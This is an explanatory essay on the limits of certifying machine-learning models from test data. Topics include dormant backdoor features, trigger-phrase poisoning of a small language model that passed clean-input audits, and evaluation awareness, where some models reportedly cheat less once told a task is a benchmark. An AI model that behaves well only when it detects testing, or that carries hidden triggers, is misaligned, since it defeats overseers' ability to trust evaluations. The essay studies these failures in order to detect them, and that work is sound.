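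Shakhovska and colleagues also compare the models' sensitivity profiles, which record the average size of the gradient of the score for each feature. They define fidelity as F = 1 − D, where D is the cosine distance between a model's profile and a reference profile, here that of f. For a linear model, the gradients are simply the weights. If ℓ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other weights, then

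F(f′) = ℓ / √(ℓ² + W²),

and a large enough W brings this as close to zero as anyone likes. The theorem states that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, there are two models and two distributions with three properties. All prediction-side certificates agree, the fidelity is 1 for f and at most 1 − β for f′, and the accuracy of f′ in use is lower by at least γ.

A monitor limited to samples from P therefore cannot tell these two models apart better than chance. If it wrongly flags 5% of reliable models, it will catch only 5% of compromised ones.

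To check the theorem numerically, Shakhovska and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to artificial data. They then made a compromised version by adding a feature whose values were all zero and giving it a weight of 8, which multiplies the model's odds for one class by about 3,000 when the feature is active. The original and compromised versions both had 82.4% accuracy and 88.2% coverage on the test data. When the dormant feature was active, the compromised version's accuracy fell to 40.9%, and its fidelity was 0.19.

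The problem remains even if the feature is occasionally non-zero in tests. If a yes-or-no feature is "yes" in a share q of the inputs from P, then f and f′ can disagree on at most that share, so their error rates differ by at most q. A second theorem shows that if a continuous feature v has a variance of at most ε² under P, the gap between the two models' certificates shrinks towards zero with ε. In the numerical check, the gap in coverage stayed below half a percentage point for ε up to 0.1, while the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4. Rare conditions cause the same problem in practice. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 approaches will be missing from about nine in ten test sets of 10,000 independent approaches.

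### Whether looking inside is necessary, and whether it helps

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of failure requires access to the model's structure. They add that, under the theorem's constraints, nobody can certify a model against such failures before deployment if outsiders can use it only through a vendor's interface.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that an approver needs an input from outside P more than a view of the weights. The theorem restricts the monitor to inputs from P, but an approver who can't see the weights can still enter v = 1 and watch the answer change. If the interface returns scores, the approver can also find the gradient by entering v = 0 and then v = 0.01, because the score rises by 0.01W. Trying each feature is easy when there are a dozen named ones, but nobody can try every combination of millions of pixels, and in that case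 access to the internals might narrow the search.

That access may not be enough either. Suppose the compromised model adds W·max(0, v − 0.5) instead of W·v. The extra term is zero until v passes 0.5, so its gradient at v = 0 is also zero. On test inputs the model has the same outputs and sensitivity profile as the reliable one, and its fidelity is 1. But with W = 16, the extra term still adds 8 to the score when v reaches 1, as in the experiment.

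The supplementary proof partly allows for this by averaging gradients over reference inputs in which every feature varies. If v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the reference inputs have a gradient of W and the check finds the term. But those inputs come from outside P, and anyone who has them could find the fault from the outputs alone. The check would also miss a term that needs several unusual conditions at once, unless the reference inputs happened to combine them. Cryptographic results show, under standard assumptions, that no practical method can find certain planted behaviours, even with full access to the weights.

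The term "fidelity" can also mislead, because it does not mean faithfulness. The gradients of f′ are perfectly faithful, since f′ does give v a weight of W. Low fidelity means only that the profile differs from the reference. An approver who receives a single model, with no trusted version to use as a reference, cannot measure fidelity.

Two poisoning experiments by Shakhovska and colleagues test the idea on real text. In the first, a linear model predicted from a message's wording whether Telegram users would forward it widely. An attacker planted a rare cue in some of the widely forwarded training messages and later added the same cue to other messages. As the share of widely forwarded training messages with the cue rose to as much as 80%, the share of altered messages that the model misclassified rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed at about 90%, and accuracy on validation data containing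 the cue rose from 73% to 89%.

The explanations did change. The distance S between the model's attributions and those of a clean reference model, where S = 1 − F, rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and the cue accounted for half of the twenty largest increases. Someone comparing the two sets of weights would have had a good chance of spotting the cue. But elsewhere in the paper, Shakhovska and colleagues set the limit for an acceptable S at 0.20, so the most heavily poisoned model would have passed.

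The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a rare trigger phrase as the cue. Once a fifth of the relevant training messages contained the phrase, the attack succeeded in at least 99% of cases, while coverage on clean data barely changed. The audit of the model's explanations also used clean inputs, which never contained the trigger, so it found nothing. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a boundary case, and they ran the attack only once at each strength. The experiment is still their closest realistic match to the theorem's dormant feature.

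### The competence envelope

The paper proposes certifying predictions and explanations together. The competence envelope is the set of operating conditions that meet both requirements: coverage of at least 88% and S of at most 0.20.

Shakhovska and colleagues measured an envelope on about 30,000 Telegram messages from January to June 2026. A model trained on 2,400 January messages had 93% coverage on other January messages and about 82% on messages from May. Reducing the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 raised S from 0.13 to 0.33, while January coverage stayed above 90%. They conclude that each check catches failures the other misses.

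The evidence for that independence is weaker than it looks. S describes the model trained in January, not the messages the model later receives, so for a given training set size it has the same value every month and could not have changed when the messages did. Measuring coverage in May also required labels from May, so the envelope recorded the deterioration but did not predict it.

A separate monitor works without labels, using signals such as the model's uncertainty about new inputs. On Reddit posts about climate, its ranking of five successive years was close to their ranking by true error. The match was looser on Telegram, because the monitor's reading peaked in March while the error rate kept rising until May. The prediction measure alone accounted for 57% of the variation in error on Reddit and 74.8% on Telegram. Adding the explanation measure raised the share to 67% on Reddit, but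 only to 75.5% on Telegram.

### The same training, different behaviour

A planted feature needs an attacker, or at least bad luck. A more common source of the problem is the ordinary randomness of training.

Suppose a model detects engine faults from vibration and temperature, each coded +1 for abnormal and −1 for normal. In the training data the two always agree. The model multiplies them by weights a and b and adds the results, so its output on any training example depends only on a + b. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference a − b keeps its random starting value. On a new engine with abnormal vibration and normal temperature, the output is a − b. If vibration is the true sign of a fault, about half of all training runs will produce a model that is wrong about this engine, even though every run produces a model that is 100% accurate on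 test data where the two signals agree.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from P. Such a procedure produces models with different defects. The researchers distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the score on P. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any training run that fits such data well will use the marks, so every copy of the network should have the same defect.

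To look for that difference, they trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, and confirmed that scores on ordinary test data stayed the same. They then applied stress tests, which included comparing subgroups, using data from a changed source and altering individual inputs in controlled ways. The experiments covered image recognition, medical imaging, language, predicting risk from health records and a simpler model in medical genomics. In every application, models that scored the same on the ordinary test behaved differently in the stress tests.

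In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

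Those figures come from a model that is small by present standards, and they aren't estimates for current ones. But the pattern still appears in recent work on images. Roder and Schweighofer found that heavier image distortion in training hurt performance on the worst group in Waterbirds, while validation accuracy barely changed. A developer choosing settings by validation accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the model that did better on that group.

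D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for each behaviour the application requires, and they found signs that training can favour the right rule without lowering the ordinary score. Retraining with a few different seeds is also an easy way to check for problems. If the copies give different answers for a new input, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since every copy may rely on the same ink marks.

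### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may be able to detect that a prompt is part of a test, for example because the company in the scenario is obviously invented. The test inputs then differ in distribution from those in real use, even if the tasks look alike. The feature "this is real use" is zero in every test, like the dormant feature v. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass all of them.

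The UK AI Security Institute examines leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee such systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested and behave the same way regardless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which behaviour stays the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's audit linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points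 out, these figures give little idea of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

Changing the prompt can test whether a model behaves differently when told it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

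Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from actual use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective or an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

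An approver can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test makes the model look better than it is. Comparing test results with decisions from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, measures the difference directly, but the model must already be in service.

### How much training narrows the possibilities

The underdetermination argument applies to every model that fits the test data, however strange, but training may be very unlikely to produce most of them, and there is good evidence for this. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 2¹²⁸ possible rules. When they set the weights at random, simple rules came up far more often than they would if all rules were equally likely.

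Honest training tends not to produce the theorem's compromised model. The gradient for the weight on v is proportional to v, so if v is zero in every training example, the weight never moves from its starting value. It will not reach 8 unless someone deliberately sets it to that value or the model was trained earlier on data in which v was active. An approver who trusts the developer and knows the full training history therefore has some reason to discount this particular danger.

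This preference for simple rules is a reason to expect networks to learn some regular rule, but it also makes shortcuts more likely, because the simplest rule may be the wrong one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that either half was enough to determine the label. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, and their accuracy fell to about chance when the digits no longer matched the labels.

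### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of models on data like their training data and on shifted data, including new photographs of familiar objects, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were nearly always more accurate on the shifted data too. When plotted on rescaled axes, the results lay close to a straight line across different model designs, training times and amounts of training data.

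This is strong evidence that the ordinary test score helps predict performance under many natural shifts, so a developer choosing between two models for such a shift should usually pick the one with the better score. But performance on Q may still be well below the ordinary test score, and measuring the gap requires labelled data from Q. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for tissue samples from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues later found cases where models with better ordinary test scores do worse under the shift (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They argue that earlier studies missed these cases because they examined too narrow a selection of models.

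A correlation across models that differ widely in accuracy may also not help in choosing between models with nearly equal accuracy. The 100 copies of BERT scored within 1.2 points of each other on the standard test, so that test could not have distinguished the copy that scored 0% on reversed sentences from the one that scored 66.2%.

Accuracy is not the only quantity that matters, and the others need not improve with it. The measurements by Shakhovska and colleagues on Telegram show this clearly for models trained on messages from January:

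| Training messages | Accuracy in January | Accuracy in May | Confident errors in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 72.4% | 61.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,200 | 79.1% | 64.1% | 7.6% |
| 4,000 | 86.7% | 66.3% | 10.3% |

More training data raised accuracy in both months, as the line would predict, but by 14 points in January and only 5 in May. With the same increase in data, the share of May messages on which the model was confidently wrong more than tripled. If the system sends only its uncertain cases to a person, the most accurate of these models would leave the most errors unreviewed.

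### Broad training data

The remaining reply is that a model trained on broad enough data will rarely receive unfamiliar inputs. The best-known example in support of this is CLIP, an image-and-text model. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP narrowed the gap between accuracy on the standard ImageNet test and accuracy on shifted versions of it by up to 75%, compared with networks trained on ImageNet.

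Broad training data helps CLIP models perform well on renditions, such as drawings, mainly by including similar images, so renditions are no longer unfamiliar to the models. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) sorted a large web collection into natural photographs and renditions, then trained CLIP models on the photographs alone. Much of the good performance on renditions disappeared.

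Broader training data helps a model's users, because fewer of the inputs they meet in practice fall outside the training distribution P. It is less useful to an approver, who has to know which inputs still fall outside P. The training data may contain many birds and lakes but very few land birds on water, and CLIP did poorly on Waterbirds, a dataset that includes such images. Nobody can inspect a web-sized collection for every such combination. An approver who wants a guarantee for another distribution Q still has to state how Q may differ from P, and a claim that the training data were broad does not do that.

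## Assumptions that give guarantees when the data change

Several bodies of theory derive a guarantee from an assumption about how a new source Q may differ from P. The assumptions differ in strength and in whether an approver could check them.

### A bound on the new error rate

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. For every model h in a class H of possible models,

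L(h, Q) ≤ L(h, P) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

The distance term ½d(P, Q) is the largest change between P and Q in how often two models in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest total L(h\*, P) + L(h\*, Q) that a single model h\* in H can reach.

The proof compares h with h\*. On inputs from Q, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on Q at most ½d more often than on P. On P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on P is at most L(h, P) + L(h\*, P). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

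Suppose H contains only the shape rule and the background rule for cows and camels, and 30% of the photographs from Q have swapped backgrounds. The rules never disagree on P and disagree on 30% of Q, so ½d is 0.3. The shape rule is perfect on both sources, so λ is zero. Neither rule makes errors on P, so the bound on each rule's error on Q is 30%. This equals the background rule's actual error but is 30 percentage points above the shape rule's.

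An approver can estimate the distance without labels, because counting disagreements requires only the photographs. A large class has too many pairs of models to try them all, so Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best such classifier misclassifies 40% of each kind, the estimate of ½d is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 20 points. But the allowance for sampling error is large. For a linear model with nine features and a threshold, their formula adds 57 points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each source, and about 7 points with a million.

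The assumption behind the bound is that λ is small. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the correct labels follow the same rule in both sources and H contains that rule. Unlabelled data can't confirm that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues mention a spam filter that learns from existing users' mail and then serves a new user. Suppose newsletters make up 30% of everyone's mail, and the existing users want them. If the new user wants them too, one filter can suit everybody. If the new user considers them spam, any filter will misclassify each newsletter for either the existing users or the new one, so λ is at least 30%. The distance is zero in both cases because the messages are the same.

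*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that measuring this term usually requires some labelled data from the new source, and *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) says it cannot be estimated without such data. But an approver who has those labels can test the model on them and get a bound on L(f, Q) without using P. The theory is more useful to developers than to approvers. Ben-David and colleagues also work out how much weight to give a few labelled examples from Q relative to many from P during training.

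### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct answer. For example, if a model assigns probabilities to "cow", "camel" and "horse", the developer might want sets that contain the correct answer at least 80% of the time.

1. Set aside some labelled photographs that played no part in training. Nine will do for the example.
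2. Score each one by how badly its correct label fits, here 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the target by the number of photographs plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60.
4. For a new photograph, include every label whose score is at most 0.60, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.40.

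A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for cow, 0.42 for camel and 0.03 for horse gets the set {cow, camel}, while one with 0.97 for cow gets {cow}.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the nine old photographs and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it falls among the eight smallest with a probability of at least 80%. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a poor model produces sets too large to be useful. The 80% is only an average over all photographs.

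Exchangeability fails when the source changes, which is why coverage fell between January and May in Shakhovska and colleagues' Telegram data.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore conformal prediction's guarantee under one kind of change in the data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input the same. The new distribution must also be fixed in advance, which excludes systems that use earlier results to choose their next inputs.

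The repair weights each photograph x by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. The threshold becomes the lowest score for which the old photographs scoring at or below it have at least 80% of the total weight, which includes the new photograph's weight.

Suppose dusk photographs make up 20% of P and 60% of Q, and nothing else changes. Each dusk photograph then has a weight of 3 and each daylight one a weight of 0.5. If the scores of 0.35 and 0.90 came from dusk photographs, the nine old photographs have a total weight of 9.5. Adding a new daylight photograph brings the total to 10. The old photographs with scores up to 0.60 account for 65% of this weight and those up to 0.90 for 95%, so the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Adding a new dusk photograph instead brings the total to 12.5, and all nine old photographs together account for only 76%. No threshold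 is high enough in that case, and the set has to include every label, because two old dusk photographs are too few to support a smaller set.

The reweighted guarantee requires the ratio q(x)/p(x), which developers usually have to estimate, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. It also requires that P can produce every input that Q can, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states explicitly. If P never produces a camel on grass, p(x) is zero for that input and the ratio is undefined. Reweighting can therefore adjust for familiar inputs becoming more or less common, but not for new kinds of input.

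*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers other versions, including results for the ordinary method when the size of the shift is bounded. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between P and Q, coverage falls by at most 5 percentage points. That bound on the shift still needs to be justified, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that the difference between P and Q can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions.

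### Looking for relationships that stay the same

A developer with data from several places can compare them. Suppose that, because of blur, the animal's shape is a reliable cue in only 80% of photographs on every farm, while the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs on farm A and 70% on farm B. In the pooled data both cues are right 80% of the time, so ordinary training does not favour either. If the background matches in only 10% of photographs on farm C, a model that weighs the cues equally, and guesses when they conflict, is right 45% of the time there, while a model that uses only the shape is still right 80% of the time.

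Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM, 2019). The model has a representation Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier w that turns them into an answer. The pair is invariant if the same w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment. For standard loss functions, this means that a given value of Φ(x) implies the same probability of "cow" in all of them. Grass implies 90% on farm A and 70% on farm B, so a representation that keeps the background doesn't meet this condition. A cow shape implies 80% on both farms, so a representation that keeps only the shape does.

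Finding the best such pair exactly is usually infeasible. The practical version adds to the loss a penalty based on the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to a fixed classifier. If the classifier is the best one for an environment, that gradient is zero.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that IRM assumes misleading cues vary across the training environments while the useful relationships stay fixed. The paper meets this condition by deliberately varying the strength of the misleading cue across its training sets, but a developer can do this only for a cue that somebody already suspects. If the background had matched in 90% of photographs on both farms, the training data would have given no basis for rejecting it with IRM.

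The formal guarantee is narrower still. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem requires both parts of the model to be linear and the environments to be sufficiently diverse. To show what can go wrong without linearity, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that matches the ideal invariant one on almost all the training inputs and an ordinarily trained one on the rest. Its penalty is close to zero, so it looks successful, but in an environment far enough from the training ones it matches the ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. Nagarajan and colleagues add that common benchmarks have only three or four training environments, which hardly represent all the places where someone might use the model.

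Early comparisons were discouraging. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several environments. Careful ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the best of the specialised methods. Both researchers had helped to create IRM, which makes the result harder to dismiss. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings, since the developer has no data from the new environment to guide the choice. Nagarajan and colleagues read the result as a sign that nobody had yet found a substantial improvement, not as a defence of ordinary training, which still relies on backgrounds.

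Ordinary training remains a strong competitor. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists similar findings on WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and in federated learning, where the data stay on separate devices. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study of language tasks in which IRM gained little, and notes that IRM's advantage depends on the amount of data and on how common and strong the misleading cue is. The benchmark from 2020 now has better entries, and *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) names SWAD and MIRO as the methods with the best results. SWAD looks for weights around which the loss hardly changes, and MIRO keeps the model's features close to those of a pretrained network. Neither method searches for relationships that hold across environments, so their success is not evidence for the assumption behind IRM.

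### Robustness and causal models

In the farm example, shape was the stable cue because being a cow causes a photograph to show a cow's shape. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. It predicts what happens when somebody intervenes by changing one of the variables.

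An invented example shows how the proof extracts the model. A doctor must say whether a patient is ill, knowing nothing about the individual, and gets equal credit for either correct answer. An experimenter describes populations in which a share r of people, chosen at random, have been given the disease and the rest are as usual. An ideal doctor switches from "healthy" to "ill" when half the population is ill. If the switch comes at r = 37.5%, the usual rate of illness x satisfies 0.375 + 0.625x = 0.5, so x is 20%. The experimenter then makes everyone in the story smoke, and the switch comes at r = 16.7%, which gives a rate of 40%, so smoking raises the risk. Making everyone cough would not move the switching point, because coughing is an effect of the disease. Enough questions of this kind reveal the whole diagram, including variables that the doctor never observes.

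If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered probabilities have an error proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after an intervention. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses a causal model to plan when the agent doesn't know which shift has occurred.

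The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every local intervention, and every random mixture of them, on all the variables in the environment. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value.
- The agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its reward. This fits classification but not flying an aircraft. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to drop this condition.
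- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that there is something to adapt to.
- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely balanced cases in which a cause has no effect on the average reward.

Shifts that bring in new variables, or that change which cases get into the data, don't fit naturally into this framework.

An approver can't use the theorem to certify a particular model, because nobody could test all those interventions. The theorem also doesn't imply that the causal model sits in some readable part of the network. But it does limit what a training method can guarantee. Unlimited data from P would show how often coughing and the disease occur together, but in general not which causes which. A drug that suppresses coughs would reduce the disease if coughing causes it, but not if the disease causes coughing. No training method can guarantee good predictions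 about the drug's effect in both cases without a further assumption or data from elsewhere.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A designer can try to detect unfamiliar inputs and hand control to something else when they occur, instead of predicting how the model will behave on them. If the detector works, the guarantee needs to hold only on familiar inputs.

Most detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides common detectors into two families. One uses the model's uncertainty, for example by raising an alarm when the model's highest class probability is low. The other measures how far the values in the network's last hidden layer are from those of the nearest training class.

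Li and colleagues argue that neither a model's confidence nor its hidden values measure how unfamiliar an image is. A classifier of cats and dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may happen to show those features strongly. The model is then confident, and its hidden values look ordinary. In one test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its hidden layer to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance. A familiar image can also look unfamiliar if it shows several objects, because the model is unsure which label to choose.

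Uncertainty-based detectors perform poorly overall on difficult cases. Across 14 image networks, Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, such a detector misses at least 60 of them and raises about 535 alarms, about 495 of them false. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors accepted more than 90% of examples from two other datasets.

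Larger models and more varied training data help, but slowly. Even with the largest model studied, trained on internet-scale data, any detector using the hidden values would have an error of more than 5%. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of odd images improved detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects under altered conditions. This matters if, for example, the model must work in haze, because it should not treat every hazy image as foreign.

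Estimating how probable an input is under P is also flawed, because a detector needs to compare that with the input's probability under Q, which the designer doesn't know. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 under P and on 2 under Q, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally probable under P, but 2 is about 7 times as probable under Q as under P, and −2 is about 400 times less probable.

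Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when detection can be learned at all from familiar data. They call it learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best detector in its class, given enough familiar examples, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up from a stated range of possibilities. Their main results are these:

- If the range includes every possible distribution, detection is not learnable. The same input may come from either source, and the right response then depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training data don't show.
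- Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is not learnable for the usual classes of limited flexibility when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Nothing in the training data fixes where the familiar region ends.
- If the designer has a finite number of possible familiar datasets, detection is learnable exactly when one model can be close to the best at classifying the familiar inputs and, at the same time, at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them.

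The last condition can hold in practice when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style from the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Anyone using a detector therefore assumes that unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones in the features it uses.

### Monitors on an aircraft

The joint report by EASA and Daedalean applies these ideas to a camera system that detects other aircraft. The system divides a 12-megapixel image into tiles, a neural network marks possible aircraft in each tile, and conventional software links the detections over time into tracks. The stated limits include clear daytime conditions, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, and a height of at least 300 feet.

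Cima and colleagues propose three layers of monitoring. The simplest layer checks listed parameters such as altitude, time and location. The next layer measures image quality, including brightness and contrast, overall and in each region, since glare in one corner can hide an aircraft in an otherwise good picture. This check can fail if software has automatically brightened a dark image, because the image then has normal brightness but still lacks detail.

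The third layer looks for kinds of unfamiliarity that nobody has listed. A tile contains 786,432 numbers, too many for standard statistical tests, so this layer first compresses it. It can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. If the compressed data are unfamiliar, the images are too, but the layer can miss unfamiliar images because compression may discard the features that make them unfamiliar.

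The consequences depend heavily on whether the system reports its own failure. Cima and colleagues rate a complete loss of traffic detection as follows:

| | Advice to a pilot | Fully autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no collision threat | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, collision threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unreported, no collision threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unreported, collision threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

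For the advisory system, every reported loss has the same rating. The columns differ because a pilot who gets a warning can look out of the window.

Some designers hope that a trustworthy monitor and a simple backup could make an untrusted network acceptable. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes such an arrangement, but EASA does not recognise it as a means of compliance. Cima and colleagues doubt that it works in general. A taxiing aircraft can brake when the monitor raises an alarm, but stopping on an active runway may be dangerous, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The monitor also can't detect that the network has missed another aircraft unless it can find aircraft itself, which is the problem the network was meant to solve. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures without making them less frequent.

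They conclude that the network, the tracking software and the monitor together need a high level of assurance, and that designers should quantify the chance that an unfamiliar image goes undetected. Estimating this error rate requires either a sample of the unfamiliar images the aircraft will encounter or an assumption about what they will look like.

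## Using explanations to find misleading cues

A developer who can't say how future data will differ might instead look for cues that would fail if the data changed. If an explanation shows that a model relies on a shortcut, the developer can repair the model before anyone uses it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that, in extreme cases, an explanation can expose such a fault from a single test image.

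The argument has four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to what the model computes.
2. It shows the shortcut on the inputs that somebody examines.
3. The person who sees the cue recognises it as a shortcut.
4. Someone can then remove the model's reliance on it.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. A less accurate method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

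*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) explains that the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. Testing on held-out data could not have revealed the danger, because the patients in that data had received the same care.

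The networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a more accurate readable model, trained and tested on 14,199 patients with 46 features each. It adds up separate contributions:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

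Each fⱼ can be plotted as a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the score. The second sum covers ten pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

This model also rated asthma patients as low risk. Its curves showed the same pattern for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had known to look for these patterns because the rule-based method had produced no rules about either condition.

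A doctor can repair the readable model by deleting or redrawing the asthma curve. Removing the asthma feature and retraining would be less safe, because wheezing is also among the 46 features and the retrained model could partly rely on it instead. The doctor can't tell from the data where the redrawn curve should go, because few of the asthma patients went without intensive treatment. The correction depends on medical judgement, and the corrected model might even score lower on an ordinary test.

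All four premises hold here, helped by the fact that the model has a few dozen features with names a doctor understands.

### A source tag on horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used an attribution method that works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels of the input image. They applied it to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image patches.

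For some horse photographs, the older classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and no one had noticed the pattern. When the researchers cut out the tag, the "horse" output weakened greatly, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The map only suggested what to edit, and the edits proved that the classifier was using the tag as a shortcut.

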